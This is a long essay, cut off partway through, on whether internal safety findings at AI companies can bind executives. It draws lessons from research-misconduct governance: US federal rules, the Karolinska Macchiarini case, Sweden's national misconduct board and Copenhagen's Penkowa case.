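# Making Internal AI Safety Findings Binding on Company Leaders

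## What it means for an internal finding to bind

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ staff to judge whether a new model is safe to train, use internally or release. In most of these companies, executives then decide whether to accept the staff's conclusion, ask for more tests or go ahead regardless. Universities follow a similar process when someone accuses a scientist of faking results. A committee examines the evidence, and a senior official decides whether to accept its conclusion.

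There are decent reasons to give the jobs of finding a fault and acting on it to different people. Finding it takes technical skill and weeks of work, while acting on it takes authority over money and staff. Reviewers also make mistakes, and an official who can reject a bad report protects anyone it wrongly condemns. But the person who decides often has more to lose from an adverse conclusion than the person who reached it, and that sometimes influences the decision, as when the head of Sweden's Karolinska Institute cleared a celebrated surgeon whom an outside investigator had found guilty of misconduct.

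A *finding* is a reviewer's conclusion on a question of fact or risk. The *deciding official* is the person with the power to accept or reject the finding and to act on it. Leaders *override* a finding when they decide against it, or when they stop the reviewer from reaching or reporting it. A finding is *advisory* if leaders may reject it on their own authority, and *binding* if they need the consent of someone they do not control to act against it.

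### Fact and action

A finding can bind leaders as to fact, meaning they may not deny it, or as to action, meaning they may not proceed despite it.

Suppose evaluators conclude that a model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. If their finding is binding only on the facts, executives are not allowed to tell the board or the public that the model lacks this ability. They may still release it, arguing that the safeguards are good enough or that rival models already offer the same help. If the finding is binding only on action, executives may disagree with it and say so, but they cannot release the model until someone else agrees.

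Leaders have a much stronger claim to final authority over what to do than over what is true. Whether a scientist altered an image, or whether a model can complete a task, is a matter of evidence, and a university president or chief executive usually has no special skill in weighing it. Whether a known risk is worth taking depends on costs and benefits across the whole institution, which leaders are there to judge. A verdict such as "safe enough to release" mixes the two questions, so reviewers who want the factual part to be binding have to state it separately. A leader who settles both questions can dispute the facts to avoid openly defending an uncomfortable decision to proceed despite them.

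### Degrees of force

Several arrangements fall between pure advice and a legally enforceable stop. Each example below starts with evaluators recommending against releasing a model.

| Force of the finding | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Advice | The chief executive reads the memo and releases the model. |
| Advice that leaders must answer in writing | The chief executive may release the model, but only after sending the evaluators a signed statement of reasons. |
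| Mandatory referral to a higher body | The chief executive cannot settle the disagreement alone and must take it to the board. |
| A veto | The head of safety refuses to sign, and the release stops. |
| A veto that an outside authority can enforce | The head of safety refuses to sign, the company releases the model anyway, and a court orders the company to withdraw it. |

A duty to answer a finding in writing and a referral to a higher body are both advisory. The duty to answer doesn't by itself stop a leader from going ahead, but it leaves a record that a board or a judge may read later, and a leader with only a weak reason may not want to put it on paper. How much a referral adds depends on who sits on the higher body. If the chief executive picked the board's members and can replace them, the referral adds little beyond a meeting. Similarly, a head of safety whom the chief executive can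 dismiss holds a veto only for as long as the chief executive tolerates it. One response is to give the power to a higher body, as OpenAI did with its board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside enforcement goes further because the company can't cancel it when it becomes inconvenient, but an outside authority can enforce a mistaken finding just as firmly as a correct one.

### The US procedure for research misconduct

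US federal regulations on research misconduct set out each step by which a case passes from reviewer to decider. They cover institutions that seek or receive biomedical or behavioural research money from the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the rules, and its Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees how institutions apply them. The current version of HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) governs allegations an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused scientist both choose the new rule in writing.

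Misconduct here means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. To find misconduct, an institution must show it is more likely than not that the scientist departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, lists what an institution must do at each stage. The procedure begins with an allegation, which anyone can make by any means. A research integrity officer (the administrator who runs the procedure) or another designated official then checks whether the allegation describes misconduct as HHS defines it, concerns work within the rule's scope, and is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. If it meets all three conditions, the institution must open an inquiry.

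The inquiry is a first look at the evidence, normally lasting no more than 90 days, and the research integrity officer may conduct it alone. Its only purpose is to decide whether the allegation has enough support to warrant a full investigation, and it cannot end in a finding of misconduct. If an official closes the case here or at the earlier check, no investigation committee ever sees it. As a safeguard, HHS requires the institution to keep notes detailed enough for ORI to later review the reasons for the decision.

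If the case continues, the institution appoints an investigation committee, whose members must have relevant expertise and no unresolved conflicts of interest. The committee interviews the accused scientist, the complainant and other available witnesses, records and transcribes the interviews, and follows up significant leads, including signs of further misconduct. The accused scientist receives the draft report and the evidence and has 30 days to comment. In its final report, the committee states for each allegation whether it recommends a finding of misconduct. The institution has 180 days from the start of the investigation to complete it, issue the official's final decision and send the file to ORI, unless ORI grants an extension.

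The committee has examined the evidence and reached a conclusion, which is a finding in the ordinary sense. The regulation treats it only as a recommendation, because HHS reserves "finding" for the institution's formal determination. The committee's conclusion is therefore an advisory finding, made to the deciding official.

Section 93.218 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines the Institutional Deciding Official as the official "who makes final determinations on allegations of research misconduct and any institutional actions". It also bars that person from serving as the research integrity officer. Under § 93.314, the official is responsible for making the final determination in writing, and it must include "whether the institution found research misconduct and, if so, who committed the misconduct" and "a description of relevant institutional actions taken or to be taken".

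So one person, the deciding official, decides both whether misconduct occurred and what the institution will do about it. Each institution chooses its own deciding official, and Winona State University's policy definition, *Deciding Official*, names the university's president. Some institutions asked HHS to let the research integrity officer also serve as deciding official. HHS refused because separate people would "better ensure a fair and unbiased outcome". HHS also requires everyone who carries out part of a proceeding to be free of unresolved conflicts of interest with the complainant, the accused and the witnesses. Neither rule makes the deciding official independent of the institution. A president with no personal tie to the accused still runs the university that receives the accused scientist's grants.

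Federal oversight comes after the official's decision. The institution must send ORI the record of the case, including the committee's report and the official's decision, so a president who clears a scientist against the committee's advice cannot keep the committee's reasoning from ORI. HHS lets ORI close the case, direct the institution to repair gaps in the record, seek a settlement or make its own finding of misconduct. If ORI makes no finding, the institution's own finding of misconduct still stands.

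ORI can also act against the university itself by reprimanding it, monitoring it closely or having HHS take over its proceedings. For substantial or repeated failures to comply, ORI can revoke the university's research integrity assurance, without which Public Health Service agencies may not release research funds. These penalties are mostly for failing to follow the procedure. They are harder to use against a president who follows every step and then reaches a conclusion that the evidence does not support, and ORI has no duty to make its own finding just because the committee and the president disagreed.

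Within the university, the committee's finding is advisory. The university must refer its decision to a federal office that has serious powers and wide discretion over whether to use them.

### Does the deciding official have to give reasons?

ORI once expected a deciding official who departed from the committee to give reasons. Its guidance page *Institutional Decision*, which is still online, says the official "needs to explain in detail the basis" for the departure in the letter that transmits the report to ORI. The explanation should be consistent with the federal definition of misconduct, the institution's own procedures and the evidence that the committee reviewed. The official may also send the report back for more fact-finding or analysis. The guidance is older than both versions of the rule discussed above, since the same instruction appears in an October 2004 web archive capture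 of ORI's *Handling Misconduct*.

The current rule contains no such duty. Section 93.314 requires the outcome and the actions, and an official can comply without mentioning that the committee disagreed. The 2005 rule was slightly stricter because it required an institution to tell ORI whether it accepted the investigation's findings, though not why. A comparison of the two texts by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) shows that HHS deleted that requirement in 2024. ORI can still find a disagreement by reading the committee's report alongside the official's decision, but nobody has to point it out.

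The eCFR text requires a committee to give "a detailed rationale" if it recommends no finding of misconduct, but an official who clears a scientist over the committee's objection need not give any.

Institutions can fill the gap themselves. COGR's *Decision Points* (2025), a guide from an association of US research institutions, leaves universities to choose whether their policies will require the deciding official to give "specific consideration or deference" to the committee. Centre College's *The Investigation Report*, part of the Kentucky college's misconduct policy, copied ORI's old instruction almost word for word. A committee's report is still advice, but the deciding official may have to answer it in writing at one university and not at another.

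### The usual chain in an AI company

AI companies have no common procedure like this one, and titles differ from firm to firm. A *safety review* is a company's internal process for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable before training, internal use or release. Usually, an evaluation team first tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. The team then compares its results with the company's *safety framework*, the published rules on which risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set threshold.

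The results then go to an advisory group, typically senior staff from safety, security, legal and policy teams. This group considers whether the tests were adequate and whether the planned safeguards match the risk, then makes a recommendation. Executives, often the chief executive or a small group close to the chief executive, make the decision. The board of directors oversees them and may receive a summary before a release or hear about it afterwards. In some companies, the board can stop the release.

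The evaluators and the advisory group have roughly the same role as the misconduct committee, and the executives are the deciding officials. But a misconduct committee examines what someone did, using records the institution has already secured, while a safety review estimates what a model might do once very many people have access to it, sometimes shortly before a launch date. That uncertainty gives executives more room to reject a finding in good faith and makes a bad-faith rejection harder to recognise. Another difference is that a university must send its file to ORI whatever its president decides, while an AI company's review ordinarily stops at its own board, apart from any reports the law requires.

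### Four features of a review

Whether leaders can set a finding aside depends on its formal force and also on four features of the surrounding review.

*Independence* means that people whose work, reputation or income depends on the outcome cannot choose the reviewers, dismiss them or edit their conclusions. It comes in degrees. A committee of professors appointed by their own university is less independent than an outside body.

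*Publication* means people outside the institution can read the finding, or at least learn that it exists and whether leaders followed it. Publishing only the leaders' decision does not count. The US Department of Health and Human Services treats university reports on research misconduct investigations as non-public, citing federal privacy law. In 2024 it dropped a proposal that would have let its Office of Research Integrity publish notices of university cases in which the office itself made no finding.

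An *appeal* lets someone who disputes a decision take it to a body with the power to change it. Who may appeal matters as much as whether an appeal exists. For example, a scientist can contest an ORI finding before an administrative law judge, but HHS gives no matching right to the complainant or the committee.

*Protection from retaliation* means that an institution cannot dismiss, counter-accuse or otherwise penalise someone for reporting or finding a problem, or that the person has a real remedy if it does. HHS's definition of retaliation covers the committee members who make findings as well as complainants and witnesses.

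## Karolinska: a university head clears a star surgeon

Paolo Macchiarini became famous for replacing diseased windpipes. Karolinska Institutet, the Stockholm medical university whose professors award the Nobel Prize in medicine, hired him as a visiting professor in 2010. Karolinska University Hospital, a separate institution, employed him part-time as a surgeon. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients there synthetic windpipes. The tubes were coated with stem cells from the patient's bone marrow, in the hope that living tissue would grow over them. One patient died within months, another in January 2014 and the last in March 2017.

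The university's leaders had committed themselves to Macchiarini well before anyone filed a complaint. In 2016 the university board commissioned an outside inquiry into how this had happened, led by a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court. Its report, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), found that the vice-chancellor (the head of the university) had started the recruitment and dealt with Macchiarini personally, in breach of the university's own division of authority. The head of the department that was to receive him thought the decision had already been made. The university had received warnings that he had been blocked from a professorship in Italy, that there were doubts about his research and that his CV contained falsehoods, but nobody passed the details to the committee handling the appointment.

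The inquiry's written summary does not call the appointment a mistake. At the press conference, Heckscher went further and doubted that a more careful process would have led to a job offer, according to Karolinska Institutet's news report, *Heckscher*.

In 2013 the hospital stopped the operations and decided not to renew Macchiarini's contract, but the university extended his professorship that same year without evaluating his work. His department asked him to describe his work, then used the description in its proposal to keep him. Anders Hamsten, who became vice-chancellor in 2013, took part in the preparations and made clear that he wanted to create a permanent professorship for Macchiarini. A year later, Hamsten was the official who had to decide whether Macchiarini had committed misconduct.

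### The complaints and Gerdin's finding

Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon, made the first complaint in June 2014. He had argued in print since 2009 that the reported regeneration was implausible without a blood supply, as *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* recounts. Karolinska's Ethics Council treated the complaint as a dispute about scientific theory, and Hamsten cleared Macchiarini of Delaere's charges in April 2015.

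The next complaints were harder to treat as a theoretical dispute. Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson were doctors at the hospital and researchers at the university, and three of them had co-authored papers with Macchiarini. Between June and September 2014 they reported seven of his papers. Six were about synthetic windpipes, and the doctors argued that the patients' medical records showed much worse results than those papers described. The seventh reported experiments with an artificial oesophagus in rats.

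In November the university asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery at Uppsala University, to investigate. He delivered his conclusions on 13 May 2015 in *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014* (Gerdin, 2015) and found misconduct in all seven papers. The 2011 paper in *The Lancet* described the first patient's condition five months after surgery, although nobody had examined the patient at that point. It also claimed an ethics approval that did not exist. A later review article did not mention that one patient had needed another operation because the implant material had failed. Another paper listed a patient's minor complications but omitted the major ones that led to death.

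Gerdin used the Swedish Research Council's definition, under which misconduct covers acts or omissions that "deliberately or out of negligence, lead to false or distorted results", so he didn't need to prove intent, though he thought the pattern of omissions strongly suggested it. He held Macchiarini, as lead author, mainly responsible.

He was also open about the limits of his evidence. He had asked to read the patients' digital records with hospital staff present, to check that nothing was missing, but he did not get permission and had to assume that his paper copies were complete. He had asked Macchiarini for the source material behind the studies in January and received a reply in April.

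Gerdin worked at another university and had no stake in Macchiarini's success. But the vice-chancellor had commissioned his report as an opinion to support the university's own investigation, so its findings were only advisory. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct found in 7 papers by Macchiarini, says English write-up of investigation* (2015), the university released an English translation that same month, so outsiders knew what Gerdin had concluded before Hamsten decided whether to accept it.

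The Swedish Research Council, a public funder, suspended its payments to Macchiarini on 22 June and called him a "clearly unsuitable" recipient, according to Karolinska Institutet's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*. This was two months before Hamsten cleared him. The council was deciding whether to keep paying him, which requires less certainty than a verdict of misconduct.

### Hamsten's reasons

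Macchiarini called Gerdin's report "a potential disastrous miscarriage of justice", as Research Professional News' *Karolinska surgeon denounces misconduct allegation* (2015) reported. He and his co-authors replied to the university with more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents, including records from the first patient's doctors in Iceland.

On 28 August 2015 Hamsten cleared Macchiarini over all seven papers. In the announcement by Karolinska Institutet (2015), Hamsten said that Gerdin had lacked significant data on two patients' condition before and after surgery. The university now had that data, and it said the Icelandic records supported the papers' account of the first patient on the crucial points. Hamsten accepted that Macchiarini had acted "without due care" in places but did not consider this misconduct. He told Macchiarini to send corrections to some of the journals.

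Hamsten was right to take the rebuttal seriously. A misconduct finding can end a career, and Gerdin had said that he could not check whether his records were complete.

But Hamsten never asked Gerdin what he made of the new evidence. Grant reported in *Organ Engineer Cleared of Misconduct* that university officials assessed it themselves. Heckscher and colleagues thought Hamsten should have heard from Gerdin, especially since Hamsten called the new material critical to his decision. Gerdin, who had spent six months on the case, might have explained why a document changed nothing, or he might have changed his mind.

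The university was also partly responsible for the gaps in Gerdin's evidence. Heckscher and colleagues found that it had apparently failed to make sure he received everything he asked for, and that it had trouble supplying research material because its documentation was poor. Some of the missing evidence came from Iceland, so better record-keeping in Stockholm would not have filled every gap. But if incomplete evidence was the problem, Hamsten could have given Gerdin the missing documents and asked for a revised report.

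The new records also did not answer all of Gerdin's charges. One was that Macchiarini had falsely claimed in *The Lancet* to have ethics approval. The university's announcement said it had not examined the lack of a permit, because the research council's definition of misconduct did not cover breaches of the ethics law. But Gerdin's charge was about a false statement in a scientific paper, which is a separate matter from operating without a permit, and medical records from Iceland could not show that the statement was true.

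Hamsten's admission that Macchiarini had been careless is also hard to reconcile with the definition of misconduct the university was using, which included negligence that led to false or distorted results. To clear Macchiarini under that definition, Hamsten needed to show either that the carelessness fell short of negligence or that it had not led to false or distorted results, even though some of the papers needed corrections.

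Heckscher and colleagues called the decision "poorly justified", particularly on the six windpipe papers. They also noted that the university had never sent any of the cases against Macchiarini to the Central Ethical Review Board, although Sweden's Higher Education Ordinance directed it to. The board was a national body with its own expert group on misconduct, so Hamsten could have obtained an independent second opinion.

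The university head may have sincerely believed the rebuttal, and none of this proves that he acted in bad faith. But he had already backed Macchiarini for a permanent post, and he had no one independent to check his reading of the evidence when he judged the dispute between Macchiarini and the outside investigator.

### From clearance to conviction

In November 2015 the university ended Macchiarini's visiting professorship and gave him a one-year post as a researcher. Heckscher and colleagues considered this "not unreasonable", since Hamsten had cleared him in August and every expert assessor had ranked him first for a possible permanent professorship. Their argument therefore depends partly on a clearance they had themselves criticised.

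In December Gerdin reviewed the clearance and the new material on his own initiative, and emailed Hamsten to say he stood by his finding. Hamsten could have asked him for this response in the summer. The university's timeline lists no action after the email.

In January 2016 *Vanity Fair* accused Macchiarini of lying on his CV, and Swedish public television broadcast *Experimenten*, a three-part documentary that showed his patients suffering and dying after failed transplants. The public reaction was fierce. On 4 February Hamsten decided not to extend Macchiarini's contract beyond November, and the university board ordered the Heckscher inquiry. Hamsten resigned on 13 February and announced a new misconduct investigation, saying the university had received information that raised questions about the data behind some of the papers. The university dismissed Macchiarini in March.

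Gerdin's finding had been public for eight months by then. Because it was public, the research council could act on it and outsiders could compare it with Hamsten's decision, but nobody who read it had the power to reverse that decision. The university reopened the case only after a film had shown millions of people what happened to the patients, and other universities that wrongly clear a scientist can't count on a film to expose the mistake.

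This time the acting vice-chancellor, Karin Dahlman-Wright, sent all seven papers to the national expert group that Hamsten had bypassed. In September 2016 the group found misconduct in the rat study, and the university adopted that conclusion in December. The group asked two outside professors, one in Berlin and one in Uppsala, to help with the six windpipe papers. Their *Report on potential research misconduct regarding six publications with Dr Paolo Machiarini* (Ganten and Björck, 2017) started from Gerdin's report, the accused researchers' responses and Gerdin's reply, so, unlike Hamsten, they had both sides of the argument.

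On 25 June 2018 the new vice-chancellor, Ole Petter Ottersen, found Macchiarini and six other researchers responsible for misconduct in the six papers and asked the journals to retract them. The university had taken just over three years to accept what Gerdin told it in May 2015. There were further findings about other papers, one in January 2018 and two in 2023.

The criminal case moved even more slowly. Prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2017 and reopened it in December 2018. In June 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm to one patient, acquitted him over the other two and gave him a suspended sentence. A year later an appeal court convicted him of aggravated assault against all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2023. The courts judged the operations rather than the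 papers, so the later misconduct investigations, not the verdicts, support Gerdin's finding.

Hamsten's clearance protected the false papers. For nearly three more years, a surgeon or patient who looked up synthetic windpipes could read that the results were good, and that the university had investigated the claims and found no misconduct. The clearance did not cause the injuries in Stockholm, because the last of those operations took place in August 2012, two years before the doctors complained.

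### What happened to the doctors

Dahlman-Wright apologised to the four doctors for how the university had handled their reports. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, had already given them a prize in April 2016. *Notification of suspected research misconduct by 4 Macchiarini whistleblowers* (2016), a post on the blog For Better Science that published one of their letters, described them as "harassed and persecuted" under Hamsten. The university's own documents give the clearest evidence about one of the doctors, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo.

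In April 2014 someone reported Grinnemo for using data from Macchiarini's research group in a grant application without permission. The accuser was a colleague of Macchiarini's, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Professor acquitted of scientific misconduct* (2015). The report came about two months before the doctors' first formal complaint, so it cannot have been a response to it. The report may still have been part of the same conflict, since Gerdin concluded that the research team had split before the doctors complained.

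The Ethics Council considered the accusation in 2015, and Hamsten adopted its conclusion that Grinnemo had been careless but had not committed misconduct. This was much the same as his verdict on Macchiarini. The national expert group later judged Macchiarini more harshly than Hamsten had, and Grinnemo more leniently. It found that many members of the research group had used each other's data to apply for money, and that this was probably a fault of the system rather than of one person. In March 2017, after Grinnemo had waited almost three years, Dahlman-Wright withdrew the finding of carelessness (Karolinska Institutet, 2017).

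Grinnemo then faced a second charge. In 2018, Ottersen ruled on the six papers and found seven researchers guilty, including Grinnemo. Grinnemo had co-authored two of the papers, although *The Lancet* had removed his name from one of them at his request in 2016. Hawkes reported in *The BMJ* that, in Ottersen's view, reporting a paper afterwards does not excuse someone who helped to write it. Ottersen also judged 31 other authors "blameworthy", a lesser criticism. According to For Better Science (2018), they included two more of the original whistleblowers.

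A serious argument supports Ottersen's ruling. Authors vouch for what they publish, and if reporting a paper removed an author's responsibility for it, a guilty author could escape blame by complaining first. Gerdin had also written in 2015 that Grinnemo should have known about some of the defects in the *Lancet* paper when the team submitted it.

But co-authors are often the only people who can compare a paper with the data behind it. If they know that speaking up will lead to a finding against them, some will keep quiet, and the false paper will stand. A university could reduce this risk by honestly recording what a whistleblower did wrong as an author, then treating the decision to come forward as a strong reason for leniency.

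Swedish law did not yet give the seven researchers an ordinary right of appeal. Some of them tried to take the decision to court anyway, but in June 2019 the Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear them.

### Sweden takes the decision away from universities

On 1 January 2020 Sweden gave the power to decide misconduct cases to a new government agency, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof). The government had concluded that universities treated similar suspicions differently and that their investigations lacked credibility. The board's annual report, *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), explains that a university had to investigate impartially while also protecting its own reputation. Hamsten had been in the same position when he cleared the surgeon.

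The government appoints the chair and ten other members to four-year terms. The members are experienced researchers, and the chair must be a current or former judge. Universities must send the board any case of possible misconduct, a threshold that lawmakers deliberately set low. Anyone can also report a case directly to the board, even anonymously, so a vice-chancellor can't block a complaint by failing to pass it on. Karolinska now defers to the board. Karolinska Institutet's *Utlåtande i ärende angående främst bristande redovisning av finansiella intressen* (2025) records that when someone sent the same anonymous complaint to the university and the board, the university's integrity council decided to wait for the board's assessment.

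Npof decides whether misconduct occurred and who was responsible, but it cannot punish anyone. The university chooses the consequences and must inform the journals, funders and authorities concerned. Within six months of the decision becoming final, it must also tell Npof what it has done or plans to do. The university has the same duties when Npof finds a serious case of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism but clears the researchers because they did not act intentionally or with gross negligence.

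A Swedish vice-chancellor can therefore no longer reject a misconduct finding from Npof, whereas a US deciding official can reject such a finding. The university still decides how to respond, and its response may be mild. Universities most often report training and information campaigns. Disciplinary measures are unusual, and most are corrective conversations.

The 2020 law also narrowed the definition of misconduct to serious fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally or with gross negligence. Under the definition Gerdin used, ordinary negligence was enough. The new board is harder for a university to overrule, but it must prove more than Gerdin had to.

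Lawmakers had expected about 15 cases a year, according to *More found guilty of research misconduct*, an article in Universitetsläraren, a magazine for Swedish university staff. Npof has received an average of 40 a year. The figures below come from Npof's report for 2024. The last column excludes cases Npof dismissed without examining the allegation, usually because they fell outside the law.

| Year | Cases received | Misconduct found | Researchers cleared | Dismissed | Misconduct rate in examined cases |
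| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 46 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 29% |
| 2021 | 40 | 2 | 23 | 7 | 8% |
| 2022 | 47 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 23% |
| 2023 | 36 | 9 | 23 | 14 | 28% |
| 2024 | 32 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 41% |
| Total | 201 | 33 | 95 | 57 | 26% |

The rise since 2021 doesn't show that Swedish science is becoming less honest. The yearly numbers are small, and Npof doesn't know why it is confirming more of the alleged faults. Npof suggests that clearer instructions on its website may have brought in more relevant complaints.

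### Appeals and objections

A researcher whom Npof finds guilty can appeal to an administrative court in Uppsala and then, with permission, to the court of appeal in Stockholm and the Supreme Administrative Court. By the end of 2024 the Uppsala court had ruled on the substance of 12 appeals. It agreed with Npof in eight, partly agreed in two and cleared the researchers in two.

Those numbers overstate how well Npof's decisions hold up, because the Stockholm court later overturned several of its misconduct findings. With that court's rulings up to January 2025 included, the courts had cleared everyone who appealed in five of the 12 cases and some of those who appealed in a sixth. The people who appealed thought they could win, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often Npof is wrong overall.

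Some reversals were based on new evidence about who had done what, while others involved a disagreement over what counts as misconduct. Npof holds that an image can be falsified even if the error leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged. The Uppsala court agrees, but the Stockholm court has ruled differently. Npof asked the Supreme Administrative Court to hear one of the cases it had lost in Stockholm, and the court declined. Accused scientists are better off than in 2018, when they had no ordinary appeal, but judges can now overrule a board of specialists on how to read a scientific image.

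Complainants cannot appeal, because the courts have consistently held that someone who reports misconduct is not a party to the case. If Npof had existed in 2015 and had wrongly cleared Macchiarini, the four doctors could not have challenged the decision. Complainants and the accused are treated differently because the accused person's career is at stake and a complainant could otherwise keep a weak accusation alive for years. But this makes the system better at correcting a wrongful finding of misconduct than a wrongful clearance, which was the error at Karolinska. The main protection against a repeat is that Npof gains nothing from a star surgeon's success.

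The law gives little protection to whistleblowers who are also co-authors. Since 2021, Npof has investigated every listed author of a paper, even those the complaint didn't name, so a researcher in Grinnemo's position would still be investigated. However, in the 2024 cases that ended in a misconduct finding, Npof cleared 38 of the 59 researchers it examined, several of them because they had no access to the raw data or had worked on a different part of the study.

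Protection from retaliation depends on other laws, which may not cover much of what people report. Universitetsläraren's *Whistleblowing reports have quadrupled in two years* examined the whistleblowing channels at 33 Swedish universities and colleges from December 2022 to January 2026. The reports covered all subjects, and only about 11 per cent of them fell within the whistleblowing law.

Npof is also slow. Cases decided in 2024 took 8.3 months on average, and some took two years. The board's chair at the time, Thomas Bull, blamed a shortage of experts. Sweden is a small country, and the work is demanding, does little for an expert's career and can mean judging a colleague. The delays are hard on accused researchers, most of whom Npof clears. The board has since added members with backgrounds in medicine, biology and chemistry so it can assess more cases itself. Gerdin needed only six months,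 but this helped little because the university then took three years to accept his answer.

The board's authority is also limited. Universities still judge lesser breaches of good practice themselves, and in 2024 they found breaches in 10 of the 50 cases they examined. The law does not cover research done abroad or at wholly private companies. Npof has received complaints about private companies but cannot examine them, so it could not investigate research at a privately owned AI developer.

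## Copenhagen and Rochester: choosing who investigates and who is heard

When Karolinska's vice-chancellor rejected an outside investigator's finding in 2015, anyone could compare the two documents and see the contradiction. Leaders can avoid such a comparison by taking a suspicion to new reviewers, or by keeping an inquiry so narrow that the people with the most damaging evidence never get to give it. The University of Copenhagen and the University of Rochester, in New York State, each handled suspicions about a rising scientist in a way that had this effect, although it is less clear that anyone in charge intended it.

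### Copenhagen: a refused dissertation and a second opinion

In 2003 the neuroscientist Milena Penkowa submitted a dissertation for Denmark's higher doctorate, a degree that some researchers take after a PhD. The three professors who assessed it unanimously rejected it. They suspected that she had never carried out some of the animal experiments she described, according to a university statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Copenhagen revokes degree of controversial neuroscientist Milena Penkowa*. Penkowa falsified key documents to cover this up.

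The health faculty's advisory body, the Committee for Research Strategy, recommended assessors for dissertations and checked rejections. In this case, it checked how the professors had handled the dissertation without repeating their scientific work. Its former chair, Elsebeth Lynge, later said that the committee had found their evaluation, a unanimous rejection, correct.

People who were involved disagree about what the dean, Ralf Hemmingsen, did next. *Rector overruled experts and favoured Penkowa*, an article in the university's editorially independent newspaper, University Post, gives the critics' version. They said that Hemmingsen sent the rejected dissertation to a Norwegian and a Swedish expert for a new evaluation, which no dean had done before, and that several committee members were "enraged".

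Hemmingsen called this false in a written reply, reported in University Post's *Rector*. He wrote that Penkowa had withdrawn the dissertation herself and that nobody had re-examined it. The faculty had asked for a second opinion on whether the professors' criticism was serious enough to send to the Danish Committees for Scientific Dishonesty, the national body that judged misconduct cases.

Accounts also differ on who chose the assessors for Penkowa's next dissertation. Unnamed sources said that Hemmingsen overruled the research committee's recommendations in 2004 and hand-picked assessors to make sure she got her doctorate. Hemmingsen said that the committee had proposed candidates in the usual way and that he had not personally put anyone forward. According to him, the faculty had to disqualify at least one candidate for having assessed the first dissertation, at least one other declined,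 and finding a new panel took a year. He conceded that the process was "somehow not 'normal'", but said the same of the one for the first dissertation.

Both accounts say that the faculty consulted outsiders after the professors had refused the dissertation, and that the new panel was not the one the research committee had first proposed. They differ over why. Lynge spoke on the record about the committee's check, but the sources for the most serious charges were anonymous, and Hemmingsen was relying on his memory of events from years earlier. The faculty's letters from 2003 and 2004 could probably have settled who suggested whom.

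A fair reason to keep the original professors off the new panel was that a candidate who submits new work deserves assessors who have not already made up their minds about her. But those professors knew better than anyone which experiments to ask about, so replacing them deprived the panel of that knowledge, even if Hemmingsen's motives were proper.

The second opinion is a problem even on Hemmingsen's own account, because it left the faculty to judge whether a suspicion about one of its own researchers should go to the national body. Three professors had refused a dissertation over this suspicion, which is much stronger grounds for a referral than a hunch, even if he could argue that a dean should not take so grave a step on a hunch alone. Two experts could judge from the professors' criticism how serious it was, but somebody had to check whether the experiments had happened by examining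 the records behind them, some of the most important of which Penkowa had falsified.

The faculty went on to hear her second dissertation and awarded her the doctorate in 2006.

### What Copenhagen agreed to investigate

Hemmingsen later became rector, the head of the university. By then Penkowa faced accusations of manipulating results and forging documents. Fifty-eight scientists asked the university's board for a separate, impartial inquiry, which could have examined the rector's part in the affair, but the board refused.

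Its chairman, Nils Strandberg Pedersen, explained the refusal in an interview reported in University Post's *Board chairman confirms*. He said the board could not hold its own inquiry because cases of scientific dishonesty had to go to the national committees. That was a good reason for the board not to judge Penkowa's science, but a weak one for not examining how a dean had handled a suspicion, which was an administrative question. Pedersen seems to have accepted the difference, because he said the board would deal with the administrative side separately. The Danish government's legal adviser would help write an account of it for the Ministry of Science, which oversees the university. The rector's conduct would therefore get some scrutiny, but Pedersen said the account would stay unpublished, so the scientists who had raised the question would not be able to read it.

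The university was more open about Penkowa's own work. It set up an international panel, chaired by Hans Lassmann of the Medical University of Vienna, to examine her research. As University Post reported, the panel cast suspicion on 15 papers. It found too little documentation for some animal experiments and too few controls, and it could not see how she had obtained such uniform data from so few animals. The panel also praised her cooperation and the amount of tissue in her archive, and said it could not clearly prove cheating. The university nevertheless announced a "clear conclusion of possible cheating" and this time treated suspicion as enough to refer all 15 papers to the national committees.

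The national committees found Penkowa guilty of scientific dishonesty in 2013. In 2015 the Copenhagen City Court ruled that she had forged experiments for her thesis and gave her a nine-month suspended sentence. On appeal in September 2016, the Eastern High Court dismissed the most serious charges but found that she had falsified documents. The faculty's academic council voted unanimously in 2017 to revoke her doctorate.

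The university's reason for revoking it goes back to 2003. The university said the faculty would have refused to hear the second dissertation if it had known about the missing experiments and the falsified documents. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that, as far as he understood, the decision was unrelated to the second dissertation's merits.

The faculty had known about the suspicion all along, since its own assessors had refused the first dissertation because of it. But it lacked proof, and to get it, the faculty needed someone whose job was to find out whether the experiments had taken place. Fourteen years passed between the refusal and the revocation.

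### Rochester: three inquiries and no students

Ranga Dias joined Rochester in 2017 as an assistant professor without tenure. In October 2020 he and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became a superconductor at about 15°C. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and most work only at extremely low temperatures. Dias's material needed enormous pressure, but the result made him famous, and *Time* put him on its 2021 list of emerging leaders.

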